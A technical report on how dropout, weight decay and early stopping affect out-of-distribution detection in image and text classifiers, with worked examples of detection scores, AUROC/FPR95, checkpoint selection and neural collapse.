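# How dropout, weight decay and early stopping affect out-of-distribution detection

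## Out-of-distribution detection and the three overfitting controls

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model resembles the model's training data. The task arises mainly with classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes. A network whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles gives one of those labels to a photograph of an apple, often with high confidence. A detector flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback procedure can deal with them. Many detection methods compute one number for each input from a network that has already been trained.

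Engineers use dropout, weight decay and early stopping during training to limit overfitting, so that the classifier does well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. These choices also affect out-of-distribution detection, because every detection score depends on the trained network. Researchers disagree about whether they help or harm detection, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

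### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

In-distribution (ID) data have the same source and classes as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data have a source or class that the training data lack. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, defines a distribution as OOD if almost all of its probability mass lies where the ID distribution has practically none.

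In practice, experimenters use image collections with no classes in common. CIFAR-10, a small and common ID set, has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, as "near-OOD" data. Their "far-OOD" data are images of digits, textures and scenes, which are easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level statistics as well as in subject.

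An input can come from a different source than the training data and still belong to one of the training classes. A blurred photograph of a dog looks unlike the sharp photographs in the training set, but it still shows a dog. A change in the appearance of the inputs that leaves the classes the same is usually called covariate shift, while semantic shift means that new classes appear. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) ties covariate shift mostly to tests of generalisation and semantic shift to detection. The classifier should answer "dog" for the blurred photograph, but the system should withhold an answer for the apple. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the blurred dog as ID.

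Detectors do not make this distinction very well. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that detection scores tend to be lower for ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs from familiar classes, than for new classes, so the detectors tended to score a corrupted picture of a known object as more foreign than a clean picture of an unknown one. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that the leading methods of its time relied too heavily on covariate shift and could easily mistake shifted ID images for OOD images. A result about robustness to blur or noise is therefore not a result about OOD detection, even where an author uses "OOD" for both.

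### From a network to a detection score

A detection score $S(x)$ is a number computed from the trained model for an input $x$, higher for inputs that look ID. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. The threshold can be set using only ID data, by scoring a held-out set of ID inputs and choosing the $\tau$ that accepts 95% of them.

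Most scores start from the logits, the raw outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ of the network's last layer, one for each of $K$ classes. The largest logit fixes the predicted class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these is the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it is still used as one. They did not treat it as a literal probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because detection depends only on how the scores are ordered and the digits usually scored even higher.

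The softmax has a weakness when many classes look alike. A network may split its probability among several similar classes, which drags down the top probability of a perfectly ordinary ID image. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, suggested skipping the softmax and using the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

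The switch made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, it raised the average AUROC (a detection measure explained below) from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define an energy that is low for familiar inputs, so the detection score is its negative. In the usual setting it is:

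$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{energy}}$, so the softmax score depends only on the difference between the other two logit-based scores. For example, logits of 10, 5 and 5 and logits of 6, 1 and 1 both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.987 because the gaps between them are the same, but their energy scores are about 10.0 and 6.0. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real inputs, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Anything in training that changes the overall size of the logits can therefore affect the three scores differently.

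*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a variant of the softmax score. ODIN first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, then divides the logits by a constant called the temperature.

Feature-based scores ignore the logits and look at activations inside the network, usually those of the layer just before the last. Let $z(x)$ be that vector of activations, rescaled to length one. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute the distance from $z(x)$ to the vectors of all the training images, sort the distances, and take the $k$-th smallest:

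$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training vector, and the minus sign makes the score higher for inputs close to the training data. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier, related score, the Mahalanobis score. It measures the distance to the nearest class average instead of to individual training images, and gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

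### AUROC and FPR95

To evaluate a detector, experimenters score a set of ID test inputs and a set of OOD inputs, then measure how well the scores separate the two. The most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

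Suppose two models produce the following scores on the same five ID and five OOD inputs.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 8, 7, 6, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 88% | 60% |
| Model B | 9, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 8, 7, 2, 1, 0 | 68% | 40% |

Five ID inputs and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. In Model A, the four highest ID scores are higher than all five OOD scores, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the remaining ID score of 2 is higher than only the OOD scores of 1 and 0. The ID score is therefore higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, or 88%. In Model B, the top ID score is higher than all five OOD scores and each of the other four is higher than three, so the ID score is higher in 17 of the 25 pairs, or 68%.

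The FPR95 threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, it must accept all of them, so it is set at the lowest ID score. In Model A that score is 2, and three of the five OOD inputs score above it. In Model B it is 3, and two OOD inputs score above it. Model A therefore has a clearly better AUROC but a worse FPR95. The reason is Model A's single ID input with a score of 2, which has little effect on AUROC because AUROC is computed over all ID-OOD pairs, but which sets the FPR95 threshold.

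FPR95 and AUROC can also rank scores differently on real networks. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against images of textures, replacing the softmax score with energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five OOD sets, the Mahalanobis score was almost 20 percentage points better than the softmax score on FPR95 but more than four points worse on AUROC. A claim that a training choice "improves detection" therefore needs to specify the measure.

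FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the threshold has to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positives are ID inputs flagged as OOD. In the example above, this convention gives Model A an FPR95 of 20% and Model B an FPR95 of 80%, which reverses their order. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable. In this report, FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID.

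### Overfitting and the three controls

A large network can drive its training error to zero partly by fitting accidental details of individual training images that do not recur in new images. Conventional overfitting is the stage of training at which error on the training data keeps falling while error on held-out ID data rises. Held-out data come from the same source and classes as the training data but are not used to fit the weights. The definition of overfitting does not involve OOD inputs. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) use it to argue that a decline in OOD detection late in training, while test performance on ID data is still improving, is not conventional overfitting. Others may reasonably want a broader definition.

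At each training step, dropout independently sets each activation in the chosen layers to zero with probability $p$. The common implementation also multiplies the surviving activations by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps each activation's average value unchanged. With $p = 0.5$, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4. The network therefore cannot rely on any single activation, or on a few that always occur together, because any of them may be set to zero at the next step. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so the whole network contributes to each prediction. Liang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0, meaning no dropout, to train the networks on which they tested ODIN.

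Weight decay acts on the weights themselves. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights $w$ a small step against the gradient of the training loss $L$, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. For plain gradient descent, the rule is equivalent to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, so a weight stays large only if that keeps reducing the training loss. Sun and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and an initial learning rate of 0.1. At those values, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, so a weight that received no gradient would lose about a tenth of its size in 10,000 steps. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.01 makes the pull a hundred times stronger.

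Early stopping changes which network the experimenter keeps but not the training rule. The experimenter holds out some ID data, measures accuracy or loss on them at regular intervals during training, and saves a copy of the weights each time, called a checkpoint. The final model is the checkpoint with the best held-out result. Training may also halt once that result has stopped improving for a while, which saves computing time. Hendrycks and Gimpel used 5,000 held-out training reviews to decide when to stop training a film-review classifier.

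Practitioners usually tune the dropout rate, decay strength and stopping point by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out ID data. As an exception, Zhang and colleagues select checkpoints with the help of a small set of OOD validation images, whose classes do not overlap with those of the OOD test images. But Lee and colleagues, writing about detector settings, object that the OOD inputs are often not known beforehand.

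ID accuracy doesn't determine how well a classifier detects OOD inputs. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, whereas a detection score depends on how large the logits are. Suppose a five-class classifier gives an ID input logits of 10, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and an OOD input logits of 10, 8, 8, 8 and 8. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.65, so the ID input correctly scores higher. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted classes and the accuracy unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.93, so the OOD input now scores higher.

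The link between accuracy and detection does not hold reliably across real networks either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but different training, and found that the more accurate ones were not always better detectors. Held-out ID data contain no information about OOD inputs, so the setting that is best for accuracy may improve detection, worsen it or leave it unchanged. The effect has to be measured for each control and each kind of score.

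## Early stopping and how detection changes during training

Early stopping ends training based on a network's performance on held-out ID data. This suits OOD detection only if detection and accuracy peak at about the same time. Researchers test this by saving checkpoints throughout a training run and computing detection scores from each one. In several of these experiments, detection peaked well before training ended, while results on held-out ID data were still improving or had levelled off.

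### The decline after epoch 60

Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Their main network was DenseNet-101, a deep convolutional network, and they used the energy score to detect OOD inputs. On three OOD sets, FPR95 improved until around epoch 60, when the training loss was already small, and then got worse. The network kept improving as a classifier over roughly the last 40 epochs, with training loss and test loss both still falling.

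Over those epochs the network grew more confident about both ID images, which the training loss rewards, and OOD images, and the two sets of energy scores overlapped more. Suppose that at epoch 60 four ID images score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and four OOD images score 3, 4, 5 and 6.5. The ID score is higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 94%. By epoch 100 every ID score has risen by 3, to 9, 10, 11 and 12, but most of the OOD scores have risen by more, to 6, 8, 9.5 and 10.5. The ID score is now higher in only 13 pairs, an AUROC of 81%, and the ID scores alone would not show this drop because they all rose.

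Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second convolutional architecture (WRN-40-4, a wide residual network), with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and with four learning-rate schedules. In each setting, some earlier checkpoint had a better FPR95 than the last one. They also followed a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as OOD data. Under all four schedules, both AUROC and FPR95 were better at a middle stage of training than at the end, so the decline doesn't depend on the 95% threshold. The networks trained with a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, which did not prevent the decline.

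A gap between the best checkpoint and the last is weak evidence that detection declines during training, because random fluctuation alone would nearly always make some earlier checkpoint better than the last. The shape of the curves is better evidence, because detection kept worsening over many epochs and did so on several OOD sets. However, the experiments covered only two convolutional architectures and small images. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical samples, which a later section examines.

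### Three stages and unstable checkpoints

A second group found a similar decline with other networks and a longer run. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, trained ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked AUROC against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They divide the curve into three stages:

| Stage | Classification | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
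| A | Training and test error both fall | Rises |
| B | Training error nears zero and test error still falls | Falls |
| C | Test accuracy is stable | Swings between neighbouring checkpoints |

The same pattern appeared on six OOD sets, with a larger network (WideResNet-28-10), and on FPR95 as well as AUROC. Cheng and colleagues call stage B overfitting, although test error is still falling and the stage does not meet this report's definition of conventional overfitting. The two groups disagree about the term "overfitting", but both observed detection getting worse while classification improved.

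Two checkpoints a few epochs apart may classify test images equally well but differ a lot in out-of-distribution detection, so the measured detection AUROC depends partly on when training stopped. Switching from the softmax score to ODIN or the energy score did not remove these differences.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues moved the final weights a short distance in a random direction and measured detection again:

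$$\theta = \theta_{\text{final}} + \alpha d$$

Here $\theta_{\text{final}}$ stands for all the weights of the finished network, $d$ is one of ten random directions, each rescaled to suit the size of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the distance. Even small values of $\alpha$ changed AUROC and FPR95 sharply, so the small weight updates at the end of training can also cause large swings in both metrics.

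Accuracy is probably steadier than detection for two reasons. The training loss constrains the network's outputs on images like the training images but has no term for OOD images, so the outputs on those can change more freely. Accuracy also changes only when a different logit becomes the largest, while a detection score can change without that.

FPR95 also varies more than ID accuracy between complete runs. Over five runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ID accuracy averaged 94.98% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, while FPR95 with the energy score averaged 35.15% with a standard deviation of 3.43 points. Some of that spread comes from different random starting weights, so it doesn't measure checkpoint instability alone. With a spread this large, an improvement of two or three points in FPR95 could easily be chance if each stopping rule is run only once.

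### Averaging the weights

Cheng and colleagues reduce the swings by averaging the weights of many checkpoints into one network. Training itself continues as before. From epoch $t_0$ on, they keep a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ and update it with each new checkpoint:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \tau\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad \tau = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}$$

At the first update $\tau$ is 0, so the average is just the new checkpoint. At the second it is 1/2 and at the third it is 2/3, so all checkpoints so far have equal weight. The paper calls this an exponential moving average, but this $\tau$ makes it an ordinary mean of every checkpoint since $t_0$. Averaging starts at epoch 100, so by epoch 200 the mean covers 100 checkpoints.

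If each weight fluctuated independently around a fixed value, averaging 100 checkpoints would make the fluctuations ten times smaller. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real reduction is smaller, but random movements still partly cancel. Cheng and colleagues add that averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter region, where a small change in the weights affects the outputs less. When they repeated the random-direction test, the averaged network's AUROC and FPR95 changed less. The method needs only one training run and one extra copy of the weights.

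Averaging steadied the AUROC curve, but the averaged network's AUROC still declined in stage B. This makes sense because averaging cancels movements in opposite directions but does little about a drift that most checkpoints share. To counter the drift, Cheng and colleagues prune the network, repeatedly removing the smallest-magnitude weights and retraining the rest.

The comparison covers pruning alone and pruning with averaging, but not averaging alone. With the softmax score, adding averaging to a pruned ResNet-18 raised AUROC from 92.94% to 93.32% and lowered FPR95 only from 46.19% to 45.95%. For a pruned WideResNet-28-10, the AUROC gain was similarly small, from 93.43% to 93.99%, but FPR95 fell from 41.55% to 37.22%. Averaging could help more or less without pruning than it did in these pruned networks.

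The combined method also did not consistently reduce variation between runs. For the nearest-neighbour score, the standard deviation of FPR95 across runs fell in two of the four combinations of network and ID dataset and rose in the other two. Averaging makes results depend much less on which epoch is chosen as the final one, but it cannot remove differences between runs that started from different weights.

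### Longer fine-tuning of text classifiers

A decline also occurs in text classifiers built on pretrained language models. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) took three such models (BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, and RoBERTa) and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, to classify film reviews by sentiment, newsgroup posts by topic, or questions by type. They saved checkpoints after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training steps and repeated the runs with three random seeds. Each step used 32 texts, so a model had processed 640,000 texts, counting repeats, by the last checkpoint.

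The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and validation loss did not rise even at 20,000. Longer training nevertheless made detection worse for all three models and nearly every score. The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC (these authors count OOD texts as positive, as Zhang and colleagues do). They recommend stopping early to preserve detection.

The one exception was the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa, which did not get worse with longer training. Beyond 10,000 steps it outperformed TRUSTED, the detector Colombo and colleagues proposed. TRUSTED averages the activations of all the layers and scores how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. On BERT and DistilBERT, the Mahalanobis score declined like the others. The decline therefore depends on the combination of model and score, and a stopping point that suits one detector may be wrong for another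 on the same network.

Early stopping based on validation loss would probably work better for these text classifiers than for the image classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It would end fine-tuning soon after the text classifiers converge, before most of the decline in detection. The image classifiers' test loss was still falling after detection had begun to decline, so the same rule would let training continue. Detection declined in the text classifiers even though all of them were trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 and a weight decay of 0.01.

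### Generative models

Generative models learn to generate data or assign probabilities to it, and a low probability can indicate that an input is OOD, though with mixed results. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) tested Glow, a generative image model, at checkpoints from the first epoch to the end of training, using a detector that measures how strongly each input would change the parameters in each layer. Partly trained models often matched or beat the fully trained ones, so detection can decline during training even without a classification task.

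*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports the opposite for a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise step by step. The researchers used its likelihood estimates to predict how large another model's errors would be on scientific problems. Of the checkpoints they compared, at 100, 200, 250, 300 and 500 epochs, the last gave the most informative estimates. The median log-likelihood of the training data stayed close to zero for the first 150 epochs, rose over the next 250 and levelled off only towards the end, so stopping early would have left the detector only partly trained. Predicting errors is a different test from separating ID and OOD inputs, but the result suggests that less training does not always improve detection.

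### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out accuracy can result in poor detection in two ways. When accuracy is still rising, as in Zhu and colleagues' runs, this method favours a late checkpoint, after detection has declined. When accuracy is flat, as in stage C, the choice among late checkpoints is close to arbitrary. With 5,000 held-out images and an accuracy of 94%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so tiny differences in accuracy mean little, but the checkpoints may differ considerably in detection. When Zhu and colleagues tried stopping on accuracy, the effect on detection was mixed, as a later section reports.

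This is consistent with the common finding that better classifiers are often better detectors, because that finding comes from comparing different networks. In Zhu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, DenseNet-101 had higher accuracy than WRN-40-4 (94.01% against 93.86%) and a lower FPR95 with the energy score (42.69% against 58.47%). One architecture may suit both tasks better than another, while accuracy and detection still peak at different times within a single run. Even among finished networks, detection does not always improve with accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection first rose with accuracy and then fell.

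A checkpoint from the middle of a run may also cost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' own method, Unleashing Mask, gives an idea of the price. It switches off a small random share of a finished network's weights, measures how high the training loss rises, and then fine-tunes the intact network until its loss reaches about that level. The aim is to return the network to something like its middle stage. With the energy score, the results were:

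| Network and ID data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | ID accuracy before | ID accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 42.69% | 33.29% | 94.01% | 92.80% |
| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10 | 58.47% | 40.40% | 93.86% | 92.68% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 78.46% | 74.05% | 74.86% | 64.55% |

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered accuracy by about one point and greatly improved detection. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by ten points and improved detection only slightly, with no gain in average AUROC (76.29% before and 76.22% after). These figures come from fine-tuned networks rather than saved checkpoints, so they are only a rough guide to how much stopping early would reduce accuracy.

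Results also differed widely between the OOD sets behind these averages. For DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, Unleashing Mask lowered FPR95 on texture images from 57.09% to 41.61% but left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-100 images (54.65% and 54.62%). With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, FPR95 worsened from 82.16% to 89.62%. A stopping point that improves detection of textures may therefore not improve detection of near-OOD images, such as unfamiliar animals and vehicles, and may even worsen it.

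The main difficulty with choosing a checkpoint on OOD data is that the choice assumes the OOD inputs met after deployment will resemble the validation images, even when those images are separate, as in OpenOOD. Unleashing Mask needs only ID data for its fine-tuning, but its ImageNet experiment used photographs of house numbers as OOD validation data to choose the share of weights to switch off.

Choosing a checkpoint on the OOD test set also favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 late checkpoints have the same true AUROC, and their measured values vary independently around it with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will on average appear almost two points better than the rest. Real checkpoints are not independent, which changes the figure but does not remove the bias. A fair estimate needs a second OOD set that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

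*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of computer-intrusion detectors, shows how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint can affect a comparison between models. These detectors learn from records of normal computer activity and flag unusual activity as a possible attack, so their task is close to OOD detection. The audit compares models built on graph neural networks with simpler linear ones, using ten trained copies of each. The graph networks had a large advantage when each checkpoint was chosen by its loss on held-out normal data. The two types were much closer when the final checkpoint was used or when checkpoints were chosen on the test data. For six of the linear models, the lowest loss on normal data occurred at the first checkpoint evaluated. The audit mainly uses the final checkpoint because this involves no selection. This makes the comparison fair, but for a classifier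 in stage B the final checkpoint may be far from the best detector.

Some recent methods rank checkpoints without labels from the new data, but most of them are not designed for OOD detection. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) and *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) both use the geometry of a network's internal activations to predict how accurately it will classify shifted images of familiar classes. In a CIFAR experiment in the second paper, the last checkpoint, at epoch 199, had the highest accuracy on the shifted images, 89.75%. Selecting by one of the geometric measures gave epoch 60, where accuracy was only 71.25%. The best checkpoint for accuracy on shifted images may therefore be the last one even when the best checkpoint for OOD detection comes much earlier, so a stopping rule designed for accuracy cannot simply be reused for OOD detection.

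GradStop and stopping rules based on loss entropy also work without labels, using the gradients or the spread of losses over the training data. They are methods for unsupervised outlier detection, where the training set contains outliers, and they rely on how the model's response to those outliers changes during training. A classifier trained only on ID data has no OOD examples in its training set, so these rules have no equivalent signal to use.

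Another option is to keep all the checkpoints from training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses how predictions change during training to decide when a classifier should withhold an answer. This separates correct from incorrect predictions well on ID data. Early results on OOD inputs are also encouraging, but the paper calls for more research before anyone relies on them.

### Stopping time and learning rate

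Stopping at epoch 60 can mean taking the epoch-60 checkpoint from a run planned for 100 epochs, or finishing a run planned for 60. These give different networks because the learning rate normally falls over a run. A high rate keeps the weights moving around a good solution, and the low rate at the end lets them settle. The checkpoint from the longer run is taken before the weights have settled.

Zhu and colleagues' main schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve from 0.1. If the curve ends at zero, the rate at epoch 60 is still about 0.035. The four schedules differ in shape, but all of them go down, as the rates calculated from their descriptions show:

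| Schedule | Learning rate at epoch 55 | Learning rate at epoch 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.042 | 0.0006 |
| Linear, in three phases | 0.042 | 0.0024 |
| Ten equal reductions | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Tenfold cut every 30 epochs | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

In all four experiments, the learning rate is low in the late epochs. The experiments show that the decline persists when the schedule changes, but they cannot separate the effect of more training from that of a lower learning rate.

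Cheng and colleagues' runs have the same problem. Their learning rate drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Training error typically falls quickly after such a drop, so the near-zero training error that marks stage B probably coincides with the lower rate. Weight averaging also begins at epoch 100. Like lowering the rate, averaging cancels some of the movement caused by a high learning rate. An average taken before the first drop would therefore be especially informative, because it might recover some of the accuracy that a mid-run checkpoint lacks without fitting the training data as closely.

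A direct test would compare the epoch-60 checkpoint of a 100-epoch run with the final network of a completed 60-epoch run. If the number of passes through the data causes the decline, both networks should detect well. If the close fit that comes with a low learning rate causes it, the completed 60-epoch run should also show the decline, compressed into its last epochs. A shorter run would then not protect detection, and an engineer would have to stop before the learning rate falls and accept some loss of accuracy. A long run at a constant learning rate would also help identify the cause, since any decline there could not come from lowering the rate.

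## How weight decay acts on detection scores

Weight decay makes a network's weights smaller, which generally makes its logits smaller too. The effect on OOD detection depends on the score. If every logit shrank by the same factor, the order of inputs by maximum logit would stay the same, but their order by softmax probability could change, as it did when the logits doubled in the earlier five-class example. In practice, weight decay shrinks some weights much more than others, which also changes the features used to compute the logits.

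### From smaller weights to smaller logits

The last layer computes the logit of class $k$ from the activations $h(x)$ of the layer before it:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $b_k$ is the bias. Halving $w_k$ halves the first term. Weight decay normally acts on the earlier layers too, and the reductions multiply across layers. For example, in a five-layer network without biases, whose activation function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 multiplies every logit by $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

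Many image classifiers also contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. It cancels any uniform change in the size of the weights just before it, so decay on those weights cannot shrink the logits directly. Instead, the decay works more like a higher learning rate. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent changes them four times as much relative to their size. The last layer usually has no batch normalisation after it, so its weights still set the size of the logits.

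The training loss opposes weight decay by favoring larger logits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and it keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. With two classes, the loss is 0.0067 when the correct logit leads by 5 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. Further growth reduces the loss so little that even weak decay eventually balances it, and the logits stop growing.

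### Shrinking all logits by one factor

Suppose a three-class classifier gives input A the logits 6, 5 and 0, and input B the logits 3, 0 and 0. The table shows their scores before and after dividing every logit by ten.

| Score | A | B | A, divided by ten | B, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.730 | 0.909 | 0.408 | 0.403 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
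| Energy score | 6.32 | 3.09 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

B has the higher softmax probability before the division, and A has the higher one after it. A has the higher maximum logit in both cases. The division therefore corrects the softmax score's ranking of the two images if A is ID and B is OOD, but makes a correct ranking wrong if B is ID and A is OOD.

The reversal is easier to see with the softmax formula written in terms of $g_j$, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others:

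$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j}}$$

Suppose the top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 6 for input A, and by 3 and 3 for input B. When these gaps $g$ are large, the smallest one contributes most to the sum of $e^{-g}$, so A's close runner-up gives it a lower maximum softmax probability than B. When the gaps are small, $e^{-g}$ is roughly $1-g$, so the score depends on the total of the gaps, which is 7 for A and 6 for B. In this example, A scores higher than B once the logits are about six times smaller.

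The energy score still ranks A higher here, but shrinking the logits can change its ranking too. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 have an energy score of 3.09, just above the 3.02 for logits of 2.5, 2 and 0. Dividing the logits by ten reverses the order, with scores of 1.21 and 1.25. When logits are very small, the energy score ranks inputs by their average logit instead of mainly by their largest.

Uniformly rescaling the features has little effect on most feature-based scores. The nearest-neighbour score uses only vectors of length one, and the Mahalanobis score measures distances relative to the spread of the training features, which shrinks by the same factor.

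If weight decay only shrank all logits by the same factor, it would be an indirect way of raising ODIN's temperature. An engineer could undo the shrinkage after training by multiplying the logits back up, which is the same as setting that temperature below one.

### When ID and OOD inputs shrink differently

Weight decay affects detection with the maximum logit only if it changes the logits of ID and OOD inputs differently. Suppose an ID input has a maximum logit of 10 and an OOD input has one of 8. If weight decay halves both, the scores become 5 and 4, and the ID input still scores higher. If it halves the ID logit but multiplies the OOD logit by 0.7, the scores become 5 and 5.6, and the OOD input scores higher.

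Weight decay may lower the logits of some images more than others. The training loss maintains a weight that responds to a pattern in thousands of training images, while a weight that responds to a rare pattern shrinks with little to counteract it. An OOD image that gets its high logit from rare patterns should therefore lose more of it than an ID image does, which would help detection. But an unfamiliar animal whose fur resembles that of a training class would keep most of its logit, so weight decay should help more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. This is only an argument, and it leaves out what decay does to the features themselves.

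### Weight decay and neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in a classifier's features when training continues after the network fits nearly all of its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho first described it in 2020. The features of each class contract towards the class average. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the pattern in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, each class's weight vector lines up with its class average, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest average.

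The usual measure of the contraction, NC1, compares the spread of features within classes with the spread of the class averages. Suppose one class has features at 1 and 3 and another has features at 7 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, the variance within each class is 1, and the variance of the averages is 9, so the ratio is 0.11. Complete collapse gives a ratio of zero. (Definitions of NC1 differ slightly between papers, so its values are best compared within one paper.)

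A short calculation from Zhao and colleagues' proof shows why weight decay matters. For any training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability. The probabilities sum to one, so these derivatives sum to zero, and so do the gradients of the class weight vectors. Only weight decay can then change the sum of those vectors:

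$$s = \sum_k w_k, \qquad s \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,s$$

Full collapse requires $s = 0$, because the weight vectors must align with the class averages measured from their common centre, and these sum to zero. Without decay, $s$ keeps its random starting value throughout training. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 5\times10^{-4}$, it shrinks to about a seventh of its starting length in 39,000 steps, or roughly 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

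This explains only one condition of collapse. One informal explanation for the contraction is that differences between images of the same class do little to lower the loss, so weight decay shrinks the weights that encode them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) gives a formal result for wide networks.

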